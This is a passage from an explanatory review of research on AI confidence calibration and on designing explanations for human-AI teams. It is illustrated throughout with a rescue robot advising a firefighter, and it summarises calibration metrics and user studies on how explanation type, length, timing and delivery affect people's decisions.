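This rule only works if the numbers are accurate. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches how often the robot is right, so a calibrated robot that gives 70% is right in about 70 of 100 such cases. Suppose a different robot gives 90% but is also right only 70% of the time. A firefighter whose confidence in her own choices is an accurate 80% would follow this robot because 90 is more than 80. Over 100 choices, she would be right 70 times instead of the 80 she would have managed alone. If her mistakes and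 the robot's are unrelated, they would disagree about 38 of the choices, and she would be right in 24 of those.

When some mistakes are worse than others, she can multiply each chance of being wrong by how bad that mistake would be. If a wasted search of the smoky east room is three times as bad as one of the north room, the robot's 70% confidence in east gives an expected loss of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. Her own 60% confidence in north gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so she should go north even though the robot is more likely to be right.

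### Measuring calibration

Nobody can judge calibration from a single proposal. Researchers collect many, sort them into bands by stated confidence, and compare each band's average confidence with the proportion that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each band weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (share of cases in the band) × |average confidence − proportion right|

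Suppose the overconfident robot makes 100 proposals and gives one of three figures each time.

| Stated confidence | Proposals | Right | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 28 (70%) | 10 points | 4 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 0 points | 0 |
| 90% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 20 points | 6 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 10 percentage points. The robot is too cautious when it gives 60% and too confident when it gives 90%. These errors nearly cancel out, so comparing its average confidence (72%) with its overall accuracy (70%) would miss most of the problem.

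The table also shows that the robot is right 70% of the time whatever confidence it gives, so its confidence can't help anyone tell good proposals from bad ones. The ECE doesn't measure this fault. An engineer could bring the ECE down to zero by replacing all three figures with 70%, and the fault would remain. To measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This robot's AUC is 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

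ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, prefer the Brier score, because the ECE depends on where researchers draw the bands. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A robot that always gives 70% and is right 70% of the time scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. One that always gives 90% with the same accuracy scores 0.25, exactly what it would get by always giving 50%. Lower is better, and on average a system gets its best score by reporting the probability it really has. The score also rewards accuracy, though, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

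### Where the number comes from

A model that sorts cases into categories usually calculates a probability for each category, and the highest is its confidence. Language models calculate probabilities for the next word or word fragment. If a model gives "east" a probability of 0.6 and "north" 0.2, software can ignore all other words and report 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 75% confidence in "east". For longer answers, software can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the word "true" as the confidence.

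Companies often don't give users access to these probabilities, which can also be misleading when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that once a model has written "the answer should be C", it is very likely to choose C, so the probability of that letter no longer shows how likely C is to be correct.

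Another method is to ask the same question several times. If seven of ten answers are "east", the confidence is 70%. A method called semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary, so "east" and "the eastern room" count as the same answer. Asking repeatedly takes more time and money, and a model can give the same wrong answer all ten times.

The easiest method is to ask the model for a number, which works with any language model. ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn that the number may partly reflect how the request is worded. Models also tend to round. In one of the tasks Michael and colleagues used, 91% of the figures from chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% of those from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Michael and colleagues also compared stated confidence with word probabilities for three models, and the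 stated figures were often slightly better calibrated.

The rescue robot's 70% could come from a record of how often it was right in similar rooms. If that record doesn't show which rooms contained boilers, the figure averages over rooms with and without them. The firefighter should then put the robot's chance of being right in this building below 70%, even if the figure is well calibrated overall.

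### What a word such as "probably" leaves out

Suppose the robot calls a proposal "likely" whenever its confidence is between 65% and 85%. A firefighter who is 75% sure of north can no longer apply the rule, because "likely" could mean 70% or 80%. She may also take "likely" to mean a different range.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to turn 11 expressions of likelihood into numbers and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, but usually gave them higher values. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The human average combines different readings of the word, since some people take "possible" to mean close to zero and others close to 50%.

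The words a model uses to express confidence can still help indicate whether its answer is right. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 115 expressions the average meaning people give it, then used those values to score answers by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, they did worse than chance.

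Duan and colleagues therefore use a model's record of right and wrong answers to work out what each expression means for that model. This helps software that reads the model's output, but a person who sees "very likely" will still give it its everyday meaning. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) instead uses research on how people interpret 35 expressions to choose phrases that match the model's confidence. The reader still doesn't see the exact figure, so it is safer to show the number when a reliable one exists.

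### How well current language models are calibrated

Language models tend to be overconfident, but how much depends on the model and the task. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, the newest from 2025, on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long observed in people.

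Michael and colleagues varied the difficulty without changing the subject by asking the models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached, then estimate the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The models' estimates averaged 34% for being within one year, but the true chance, according to official life tables, was about 10%. For being within 20 years, their estimates averaged 81% and the true chance was 92%. The average expected calibration error (ECE) on this task was 3.7 points for reasoning models and 15 points for chat models.

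ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models, most of them newer than these, on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for picking one of the four options at random and always stating 25%.

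Three later experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether portraits were real or AI-generated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) asked questions about invented financial documents. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had the model choose open mathematical conjectures and estimate its chance of settling each one before it tried.

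| Task | Average stated confidence | Actually right or solved |
|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 93% | 93% |
| Financial documents | 98.5% | 83% |
| Open conjectures | 62% | 10% |

The differences between rows are large enough that good calibration on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another. They are also somewhat exaggerated, for two reasons. Sánchez found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of details such as date formats. And the conjecture experiment included only problems that the model had given at least a 50% chance, which favoured those whose chances it had overestimated.

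Even very inaccurate confidence figures can help people choose where to start. Khaitan and colleagues analysed 87 conjectures, of which the model solved nine. It solved four of the 17 to which it had given at least a 75% chance of success, but only five of the other 70. The AUC was 0.71, so a mathematician could reasonably start with the conjectures that had the highest figures, as long as she didn't treat the figures as accurate probabilities.

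Other models behaved differently on the same tasks. When Claude Fable 5 gave a confidence of at least 90% on the financial documents, its confidence averaged 94.5% and it was right 94.8% of the time. But when it gave between 80% and 89%, it was right in only 13 of 20 cases. On the portraits, most of the models that Kim and colleagues tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points, while the leading models released in July were close to calibrated or slightly too cautious. Designers therefore need to check that a model's confidence matches its accuracy on the task people will use it for, and again when the model changes.

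### What users infer without a number

Most people who use a language model never see its probabilities, so they have to judge its confidence from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how much information about the model's confidence is lost this way. Participants saw questions with answers and explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models are old, but the experiment mainly tested what readers can learn from ordinary explanations.

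People could barely tell the models' right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates separated the two with an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities. People also generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. This overestimation may be partly due to the choice of questions, because Steyvers and colleagues spread them evenly over levels of model confidence and so included more doubtful answers than a user would normally see.

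In a further experiment with 179 people, the explanations varied in length and began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People adjusted their estimates to the wording. They also gave higher estimates after longer explanations, although the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's probability. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Few participants knew the subjects well, and learning that answer A is doubtful doesn't tell a person whether B, C or D is right. The firefighter's task is easier when there are only two rooms, because a reason to doubt one is a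 reason to choose the other.

### What people do with the number

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early experiment that found the same gap between judging advice well and deciding well. In it, 72 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, received help from a model, and then chose between their own prediction and the model's. Some saw the model's confidence as the number of times out of ten that it was right about similar people. The rescue robot could express its confidence the same way, as "right 7 times out of 10 in rooms like this".

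The model's confidence was well calibrated, and people who saw it chose the model's prediction more often when that confidence was above 80%. Their final accuracy did not improve, partly because participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. Even when the model was unsure, their own judgement was on average a worse choice. In a follow-up with nine people, SHAP attributions improved neither accuracy nor people's sense of when to rely on the model.

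*Why not both?* (2025) used a similar task but chose cases where people and the model were about equally accurate. Its 112 participants each judged 16 people's salaries before and after seeing the model's advice. The cases covered every combination of a sure or unsure person with a sure or unsure model, and the model was right 75% of the time. There were four groups, and each group after the first saw everything the previous group saw, plus one addition.

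| What the group saw | Final accuracy above the model's 75% | Better than their own first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | No | Yes |
| Added the model's confidence | Yes | Yes |
| Added the model's success rate for each salary group | Yes | No |
| Added attributions | Yes | No |

The table counts only statistically significant differences. *Why not both?* concludes that confidence was enough to raise accuracy. This is plausible, but people who saw only the prediction also improved on their first answers, and the last two groups started out more accurate than the others, which left them less room to improve. The evidence on when advice helped is clearer, and it fits the decision rule. In every group except the third, accuracy rose mainly when the person was unsure and the model was sure. Advice made almost no difference when the person was sure and the model was not.

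The third group's extra figure was easy to misread. It showed the proportion of people earning more than $100,000 whom the model identified as high earners. A person deciding whether to follow a prediction of "more than $100,000" needs to know how often such predictions are right, and that proportion can be much higher or lower. When participants were unsure and the model's confidence was high, those who saw the extra figure switched to a high-salary prediction 41% of the time, compared with 57% for those who saw only the confidence. The group that saw the extra figure may have been more cautious because they misread it.

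Attributions did not raise accuracy further, but they helped people understand the model. In a test afterwards, 64% of the group that saw attributions could name the most influential input for a given person, and nobody in the other groups could. The attribution group was also better at predicting the model's output and at picking a change that would reverse it, although it had seen no counterfactual explanations. It was no better at spotting the model's mistakes. When both the people in this group and the model were sure, their accuracy fell slightly after they saw the advice, perhaps because a confident prediction was harder to resist when it came with reasons.

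The decision rule also needs an accurate estimate of the person's own chance of being right. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet they were right only 50% of the time after seeing its answer. The surer they were of their own answer, the less often they switched when the AI's answer was different. Each extra point on the confidence scale lowered the odds of switching by about 42%. Their confidence was not accurate enough to justify this, and many of them would have done better by giving it less weight. A robot that recorded the firefighter's choices as well as its own could show her both success rates, so she would not have to guess hers.

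## Fitting an explanation into a short message

Suppose the robot's messages appear on a screen on the firefighter's wrist, with room for 100 characters. If she reads four words a second, a 13-word message takes her more than three seconds, during which she isn't watching the ceiling. Limiting the demand on her attention is harder than limiting characters or reading time, because a message that fits the screen can still draw her eyes away at a bad moment.

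### The five explanations in 100 characters

The original sentences about the east room range from 66 characters (confidence) to 147 (causal), counting spaces and punctuation. Most leave out the proposal, which the message has to include if the firefighter hasn't seen it elsewhere. Each short version below starts with the proposal.

| Type | Message | Characters | What it leaves out | What has to stay |
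|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributive | Search east. Heat +3, smoke −1, distance +1 compared with an average room. | 74 | East's total score | The largest share, its sign and the baseline |
| Causal | Search east. The sensors picked up strong heat there, so it scored highest. | 75 | The robot's rule of proposing the highest-scoring room | The heat, and the fact that it is a sensor reading |
| Contrastive | Search east, not north. More heat outweighs thicker smoke and a longer route. | 77 | The two heat readings | The foil and the deciding difference |
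| Counterfactual | Search east. With smoke there above 0.5 (now 0.4), the proposal would be north. | 79 | Only a few words | The threshold, the current reading and the other room |
| Confidence | Search east. 70% sure this is the right room to search first. | 61 | Whose estimate it is | The number, and what it is the chance of |

The attributive message uses the shares measured from an average room and has to name that baseline so the firefighter can tell what "+1" for distance means. The causal message can leave out the robot's rule, because it never changes and she can learn it in training. "Possible survivor in east" would need only 25 characters, but it replaces the reading with a guess, and a boiler can produce the same reading.

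The contrastive message could stop after "More heat", at 34 characters, but then she would not know that smoke and distance both favour north. In the counterfactual message, the threshold is of little use without the current reading, because she needs both to see how close the choice was. That message also has room for a second threshold: "Search east. North if heat there is below 0.75 (now 0.8) or smoke above 0.5 (now 0.4)." If she knows about the boiler, this 86-character version would help her more, but it takes more effort to read than its length suggests.

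Confidence is the easiest type to shorten, but it's also easy to shorten too much. "Search east (70%)" has only 17 characters, but she might read 70% as the chance that someone is in the room. Confidence needs so little space that it can share a message with another type, as in this 88-character example: "Search east, not north (70% sure). More heat outweighs thicker smoke and a longer route."

### Choosing which reasons to keep

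A robot that weighed twenty inputs could not list them all in 100 characters, so its software would have to select some of them. A contrast leaves out whatever the two rooms share, but several differences can remain. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) take three criteria for selecting reasons from research on how people explain things. People favour reasons that are relevant to the question, abnormal (unusual for such cases) or changeable.

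For the robot, the most relevant input is heat, the only one that favours east over north. Heat is also the most abnormal input. Measured by the typical difference between rooms, as in the search for counterfactuals, east's heat signal is 1.5 typical differences above the average room's, while its smoke and distance are each one from average. But in the hotter building, where the average heat signal is 0.9, east's heat is only half a typical difference from average. Smoke or distance would then be the most abnormal input, although heat would still put east ahead of north. Changeability is a more useful criterion for a loan applicant who wants another outcome than for a firefighter who is judging advice.

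Lai and colleagues tested whether highlighting only relevant words helps people judge film reviews. An AI judged whether each review was positive or negative and highlighted the words that had counted most. The selective version greyed out words that people considered irrelevant, such as "this" and "movie". In one experiment, these words were chosen using input from earlier participants. On randomly chosen reviews, half of which the AI had judged wrongly, selective highlights raised people's accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8%. They also reduced how often people followed the AI's wrong judgements, from 44.4% to 31.5%, and people took about the same amount of time.

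In another experiment, participants had to mark the relevant words themselves before they started. Their accuracy did not improve, and they found the task more mentally demanding. The accuracy result is weak evidence, because everyone judged the same 20 reviews and two of those caused many of the mistakes. Still, the extra effort is a reason to have experienced firefighters choose the relevant inputs in advance, rather than asking each user to do it.

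A relevance filter can also hide a fault in the AI. A word such as "this" may have affected the AI's judgement, and greying it out makes the AI look more sensible than it was. If the robot's score depended on the room's number, a filter that kept only sensible-looking inputs would hide the one input that should make the firefighter distrust the score. The software could reduce this risk by always showing the input that contributed most to the score.

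Once the software has chosen a reason, it can keep the message short by filling in a template, such as "Search [room], not [room]. More [input] outweighs [inputs]." After a few messages, the firefighter knows where to look for the deciding reason. The designer needs several templates, though. This one would be wrong if the recommended room were hotter, clearer and nearer than the other, because there would be nothing to outweigh.

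### Trading understanding against workload

Information theory offers a more general way to decide how much to leave out. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, describe the best short explanation as the one that makes this quantity as large as possible:

I(Y;Z) − β × I(X;Z)

Here X is the full detail, such as which room a score belongs to, Y is what the user needs to predict, such as the room's score, and Z is the shortened version of X that the user receives. I(Y;Z) is how much information Z carries about Y, and I(X;Z) is the complexity of Z, or how much of the detail in X it keeps. Both are measured in bits, and one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely options. β (beta) sets how heavily complexity counts, so a larger β leads to a coarser explanation.

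Suppose the building has four rooms, which score 4 (east), 3.5 (north), 1 (west) and 0.5 (south). The robot could give all four scores, or group the rooms and give only each group's average. If every room is equally likely to matter, the options compare as follows.

| Grouping | Scores the firefighter reads | Complexity | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every room separate | 4, 3.5, 1 and 0.5 | 2 bits | 0 |
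| East with north, west with south | 3.75 and 0.75 | 1 bit | 0.06 |
| East with south, north with west | 2.25 and 2.25 | 1 bit | 2.31 |
| All rooms together | 2.25 | 0 bits | 2.31 |

Both ways of pairing the rooms provide the same number of bits of information, because each narrows four possible scores to two. But pairing east with south is no better for estimating a score than grouping all the rooms together. Sanneman and colleagues therefore replace the first term with distortion, the average squared error in the last column.

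Pairing east with north gives a very small error with half the complexity of the full list, but it hides the half-point lead that decides the robot's proposal. The firefighter can use this explanation to see which rooms are worth searching, though not to choose between east and north. The designer therefore has to define Y based on the decision the user is about to make, because the formula cannot define it.

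Sanneman and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether these quantities match what people experience, and analysed data from 45 people in each. Participants saw simplified heat maps of where an agent could earn reward, divided into one to eight regions. They then ranked parts of the map by reward, planned a path to collect as much of it as possible, and rated their workload.

In the experiment with maps of a grid, people understood less as distortion rose, with correlations between −0.63 and −0.97. Workload rose with complexity, although the correlation was significant for only one of the two grids (0.53, against 0.23 for the other). In the experiment with colours, rankings were worse when distortion was higher, but distortion had no detectable effect on the paths people planned. The researchers suspect that participants struggled because they had to read one chart and apply it to another.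 A wrist screen could cause the same problem if the firefighter has to match its map to the corridor in front of her.

The researchers suggest setting the highest acceptable workload, finding the complexity that produces it, and then choosing the explanation with the least distortion at that complexity. This order is sensible, but the participants had no time limit, and they were learning a whole reward scheme rather than checking one proposal. Designers therefore can't use these experiments to determine how many bits a firefighter can take in during three seconds. Someone would have to measure that in realistic drills.

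### Whether people read it

An explanation of the right length still doesn't help people who don't read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found by accident that many participants didn't read the explanations closely. Participants predicted whether university students would drop out, saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation, and then made a final choice. To check attention, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong option in one of the explanations. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. Across the whole experiment, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8% of cases.

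Participants seem to have skipped explanations that they didn't expect to tell them anything new. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. The 283 people in the analysis took only about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them. Carelessness is a less likely reason, since quick answers were at least as accurate as slow ones, perhaps because people spent longer on the hard cases.

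If a robot had access to the firefighter's direction, it could therefore send just "Agreed: east" when she was already heading east, and give its reasons only when it disagreed. The risk is that both of them may be relying on heat from the boiler. Naming the deciding input ("Agreed: east, for the heat") adds 14 characters and gives her a chance to notice this.

The form of the explanation also affected how long people took. Highlights in the table of data, a bar chart and a written text all showed how much each input had counted. People took 1.9 times as long with highlights as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4.0 times as long with the text. The researchers changed how they produced the AI's advice before testing the chart and the text, so the format may not account for all of the difference.

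The extra time did not clearly improve judgement. The text and the bar chart made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer. But participants with no experience of AI who read the text switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), which tested how well people find errors in language models' output, also found that length alone did not reliably improve accuracy. People did better when the model's explanation was correct.

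### When to send it

Interrupting someone who is busy requires a stronger reason than sending a message she can read at leisure. The simplest rule is to send a message only when it could change what she does next. The drones in the treasure hunt followed a similar rule and explained their advice only when it differed enough from what the player probably expected. For the rescue robot, a message about the east room is worth sending if the firefighter is about to enter the north room, but probably not if she is already in the east room.

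*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) shows why an AI agent shouldn't report every decision. In the study, a person and an agent share a kitchen in Overcooked-AI, a simple cooking game. Ten times a second, the agent chooses one of twelve subtasks, such as fetching an onion or serving soup. In a pilot with eight students, the game displayed every choice. The students could not keep up with the messages, and many of the changes in subtask did not affect what they should do.

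The researchers then limited messages to four triggers, each with its own templates.

| Trigger | When the agent sent a message | The same wording for the rescue robot |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The player was in the agent's way | "Excuse me, I want to enter the east room." |
| Critical step | The agent chose a subtask that the team's progress depended on | "I'll clear the corridor." |
| Distance | The agent had moved a set number of squares since its last message | "I'm going to search the east room." |
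| New subtask | The agent switched to a different subtask | "Now I'll search the north room." |

The agent had to wait at least six seconds between messages, so it could send at most about 14 in an 80-second game. Text stayed on the screen for four seconds. Of the 38 players, 14 got the messages as text, 10 heard them in a synthetic voice, and 14 got none. Everyone played four games.

The messages did not significantly affect the score. Players who got them averaged 114 points and those who didn't averaged 125 (p = 0.14). Scores rose faster among players who got messages, by 9.3 points per game instead of 4.6, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.09). These averages imply that players with messages started about 18 points behind and ended about 4 behind. Most of the players were experienced gamers who may have worked out the agent's behavior without help, and the experiment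 was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

All these messages reported what the agent was doing or about to do without giving reasons, so they fit none of the five types of explanation. The experiment provides evidence about timing and delivery, but doesn't show whether a contrast or a counterfactual would have helped at the same moments.

Instead of using triggers, a system can let the user ask for explanations. Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming* that asking takes more effort than receiving. A person has to work out what she needs to know, write and send a question, watch for the answer and process it. When the robot sends the information unprompted, she only has to watch for it and process it. In their pilot, most people who could have asked for explanations never did.

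In one experiment, 60 people searched a collapsed building in Minecraft, a video game set in a world of blocks. Each participant followed a robot's video feed and marked victims and damage on a map. The robot, which a researcher secretly controlled, sometimes left its planned route. Depending on the group, it explained these changes automatically, only on request, or never. A fourth group could also request explanations and had practised starting conversations with the robot.

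How the robot explained itself did not significantly affect the number of victims people marked correctly (p = 0.73) or their workload (p = 0.42). The practice led people to ask for more updates, but not to ask "why" more often. Their maps were less accurate than those of people who got automatic explanations, although the overall difference between the four groups was not significant.

Chiou and colleagues recommend a moderate number of explanations, but they base this advice on a further analysis of how scores varied with the number of explanations. Teams that were already struggling may have needed more explanations. Participants could also see most blocked doorways in the video, so they often knew why the robot had turned back. The group that received automatic explanations had the least experience of Minecraft, which may have hidden a benefit of those explanations.

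It is probably most practical to send the firefighter the deciding reason automatically and keep the rest one tap away. She may never open the details during a search, so the short message has to be safe to act on by itself.

### Text or speech

Several Overcooked players who got text messages did not notice them until the later games. One explained that the messages were at the bottom of the screen, while the action was in the middle. Everyone who got spoken messages noticed them, and reported workload did not differ detectably between text and speech. Speech therefore seems better for someone whose eyes are busy.

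But speech made players feel less close to the agent. On a seven-point scale of how strong a bond they felt with it, players who heard its messages averaged 3.23, compared with 4.26 for those who read them and 4.65 for those who got no messages. The difference between the last two groups was not significant.

Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that people treat a spoken intention as a promise. But the agent was not bound by what it announced, because it chose its subtask again at every step. It might say that it was fetching an onion and then do something else a moment later. A player in the text group noticed this and started watching what the agent did instead of trusting its messages. Speech would have made the contradiction harder to miss. This explanation is plausible but untested. Only ten people heard the voice, which varied with their browser, and they may simply have found it unpleasant.

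The rescue robot could easily make the same mistake. East leads by half a point, so if the smoke reading moved back and forth between 0.4 and 0.6, the robot would keep changing its proposal. A designer could have it announce a new room only when that room leads by a full point or has led for several seconds. The firefighter would hear about some real changes a little late, but she would not turn round in the corridor every time the smoke shifted.

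Speech also competes with other sounds. At 150 words a minute, the 13-word contrastive message takes about five seconds to say, and the listener can't skim it. If a radio call or a voice behind a door comes during those seconds, text would be better. The Overcooked experiment could not test this because its players had nobody else to listen for.

### When more detail helps

An explanation can teach people more about a robot and still slow them down. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested both effects in Minecraft, where a person built a house with a robot that gathered materials. One version of the robot displayed a status message, a short phrase about its current action. Another gave a causal explanation by displaying its rules as a small decision tree, a branching diagram of the conditions that led to each action, with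 the current path highlighted.

First, 48 people watched recordings and answered questions whenever the researchers paused the playback. Both displays helped people understand what the robot was doing, but only the tree significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next. Then 30 other people played. The 13 slower players finished the house sooner with the phrase than with the tree or no explanation. The 17 faster players took longer with explanations than without them.

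Even so, players generally thought the robot with the tree was more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations. Paleja and colleagues suspect that the faster players could already guess what a helpful robot would do, so looking at the display only slowed them down. The researchers divided the players into fast and slow groups after seeing how long each took to build a house alone, and both groups were small. The pattern needs to be tested again with groups chosen in advance.

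In *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork*, Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2023) varied how much a simulated robot explained its suggestions to 60 people, who each had eight minutes to rescue victims with its help. The robot could give confidence, attributive and counterfactual explanations. For one group, it varied the amount of explanation at random. For the others, it explained more when a person's score fell behind, when the person rejected its suggestions, or when their estimated workload was low.

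The group that got more reasoning when they fell behind scored 19.2 points on average, compared with 25.0 for the group that got random amounts (p = 0.025). They were more satisfied with the explanations, though (4.23 against 3.74). Verhagen and colleagues think the struggling players lost time reading, which lowered their scores further and so brought them even more text.

The evidence for this is limited. The researchers compared three adaptive robots with the random one on several measures, so a single difference of this size could be due to chance. They also did not test the opposite rule, which would give a struggling person less to read. Giving more reasoning when workload was low did not significantly change the score, although it raised trust.

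Fuller explanations have helped people in at least one demanding task, diagnosing spacecraft faults. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) had 30 people diagnose simulated faults with an AI agent. People performed better and were more aware of the situation in sessions with explanations than in sessions without them.

*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that compared two levels of detail. Basic explanations described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, while advanced ones gave it as a number and added a detailed justification. Participants did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the advanced explanations helped most in these cases. Because the advanced explanations differed from the basic ones in two ways, the result can't show whether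 people needed the number, the justification or both.

The difference from Minecraft may come from what people have to do while they read. A player has to stop building to study the robot's rules, but someone diagnosing a fault has to weigh evidence anyway, and a good justification supplies some of it. Any reading interrupts the firefighter while she is crawling down the corridor, but at the junction between the two rooms she has to weigh the evidence for each.

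The robot could therefore adjust the length of its message to how close the choice is, as well as to the moment. If east led by five points, "Search east" might be enough. When east leads by half a point and the robot is only 70% sure, the contrast with north is worth the extra three seconds if it reaches her before she chooses a door.

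## Experiments that compare several types

An experiment on one type of explanation can show whether it works better than no explanation, but the designer of the rescue robot has to choose between types, which requires testing several on the same task. Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) compared several types in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task*, using a simulator in which a person works with an autonomous system. They measured performance, workload, trust, preference and situation awareness (knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next). Measuring all of these together can show whether the type people like best is also the one that helps them most, which was not the case in the treasure hunt.

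Choosing an explanation for the firefighter's wrist screen requires knowing how the five types compare when each has to fit into 100 characters. No published experiment appears to test all five within a fixed message length. The closest one tests four of them, or close equivalents, but its explanations range from a single sentence to a flow chart.

### Seven explanations for common-sense questions

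In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Silva, Schrum and colleagues had 286 people answer multiple-choice questions with help from a virtual agent. Each question followed a short paragraph about an imaginary person and was about that person's preferences, plans or past actions, so people could usually answer it with common sense. The agent suggested an answer, which was right for nine of the 14 main questions. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and their score so far.

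One group saw only the suggestions, and seven groups also saw explanations. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand. When the agent was wrong, its explanation supported the wrong answer. At the end, participants rated the agent's explanations and suggestions on 30 items, for a total between 30 and 210. The table gives the average ratings, with a version of each explanation for the rescue robot.

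| What the agent added | Closest type | The same for the rescue robot | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second-likeliest answer and what would have made it the likeliest | Counterfactual | "North is second. It would be first if smoke in east were above 0.5." | 177 |
| Three similar cases with their answers | None of the five | "Here are three earlier searches with similar readings." | 172 |
| The most relevant feature, in a sentence | Attributive | "The heat signal in east counted most." | 170 |
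| A relevance score for each feature | Attributive | "Heat +3, smoke −1, distance +1." | 167 |
| The percentage of experts who chose the answer | Confidence | "70% of experts chose east." | 166 |
| A flow chart of true-or-false checks | Causal | "Does east score higher than north? Yes, so search east." | 164 |
| Nothing | – | "Search east." | 158 |
| A table of probabilities for all the answers | Confidence | "East 70%, north 30%." | 145 |

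Participants rated the probabilities significantly lower than every other explanation, and the counterfactual was the only explanation they rated significantly higher than no explanation. But the groups did not differ significantly in how many questions they got right, how much they trusted the agent, how often they followed its advice or how long they took.

Probabilities received a low rating partly because the questionnaire included items such as "I understood the agent's reasoning", and a probability doesn't include any reasoning. The firefighter would still need the robot's 70% probability to decide whose judgement to follow.

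Wording also seems to have mattered. Both confidence explanations gave percentages, but the sentence about experts scored 21 points more than the table of probabilities. The six explanations other than the table all scored within 13 points of each other. The mention of experts may explain part of the gap, because it attributes the percentage to a source people respect. The counterfactual had a different advantage, since it was the only sentence that also named the runner-up.

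Silva and colleagues also found that people who rated the agent as more explainable answered slightly more questions correctly. The correlation was 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in scores. Participants saw their score throughout the session before they rated the agent, so doing well may have led them to rate it more highly. The group without explanations gave the agent an average of 158 points on a questionnaire that was mostly about explanations, so the ratings probably partly reflect general goodwill towards the agent.

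### Four explanations for loan applications

Common sense is less useful for judging loan applications. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people, most with little experience of lending, to accept or reject applications described by eleven attributes, such as income and credit history. One group decided without the AI, while another saw its prediction, its confidence and its 83% accuracy in earlier tests.

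The other four groups saw all of this and one explanation:

- three similar past applications;
- a bar chart of SHAP values, which is an attributive explanation;
- an if-then rule that covered the case, which is closest to a causal explanation;
- three counterfactual versions of the application.

All participants practised on eight applications with feedback, then decided eight more without feedback and earned a small bonus for each right decision. The AI was right about only five of the second eight, because the researchers had deliberately included more of its mistakes than usual.

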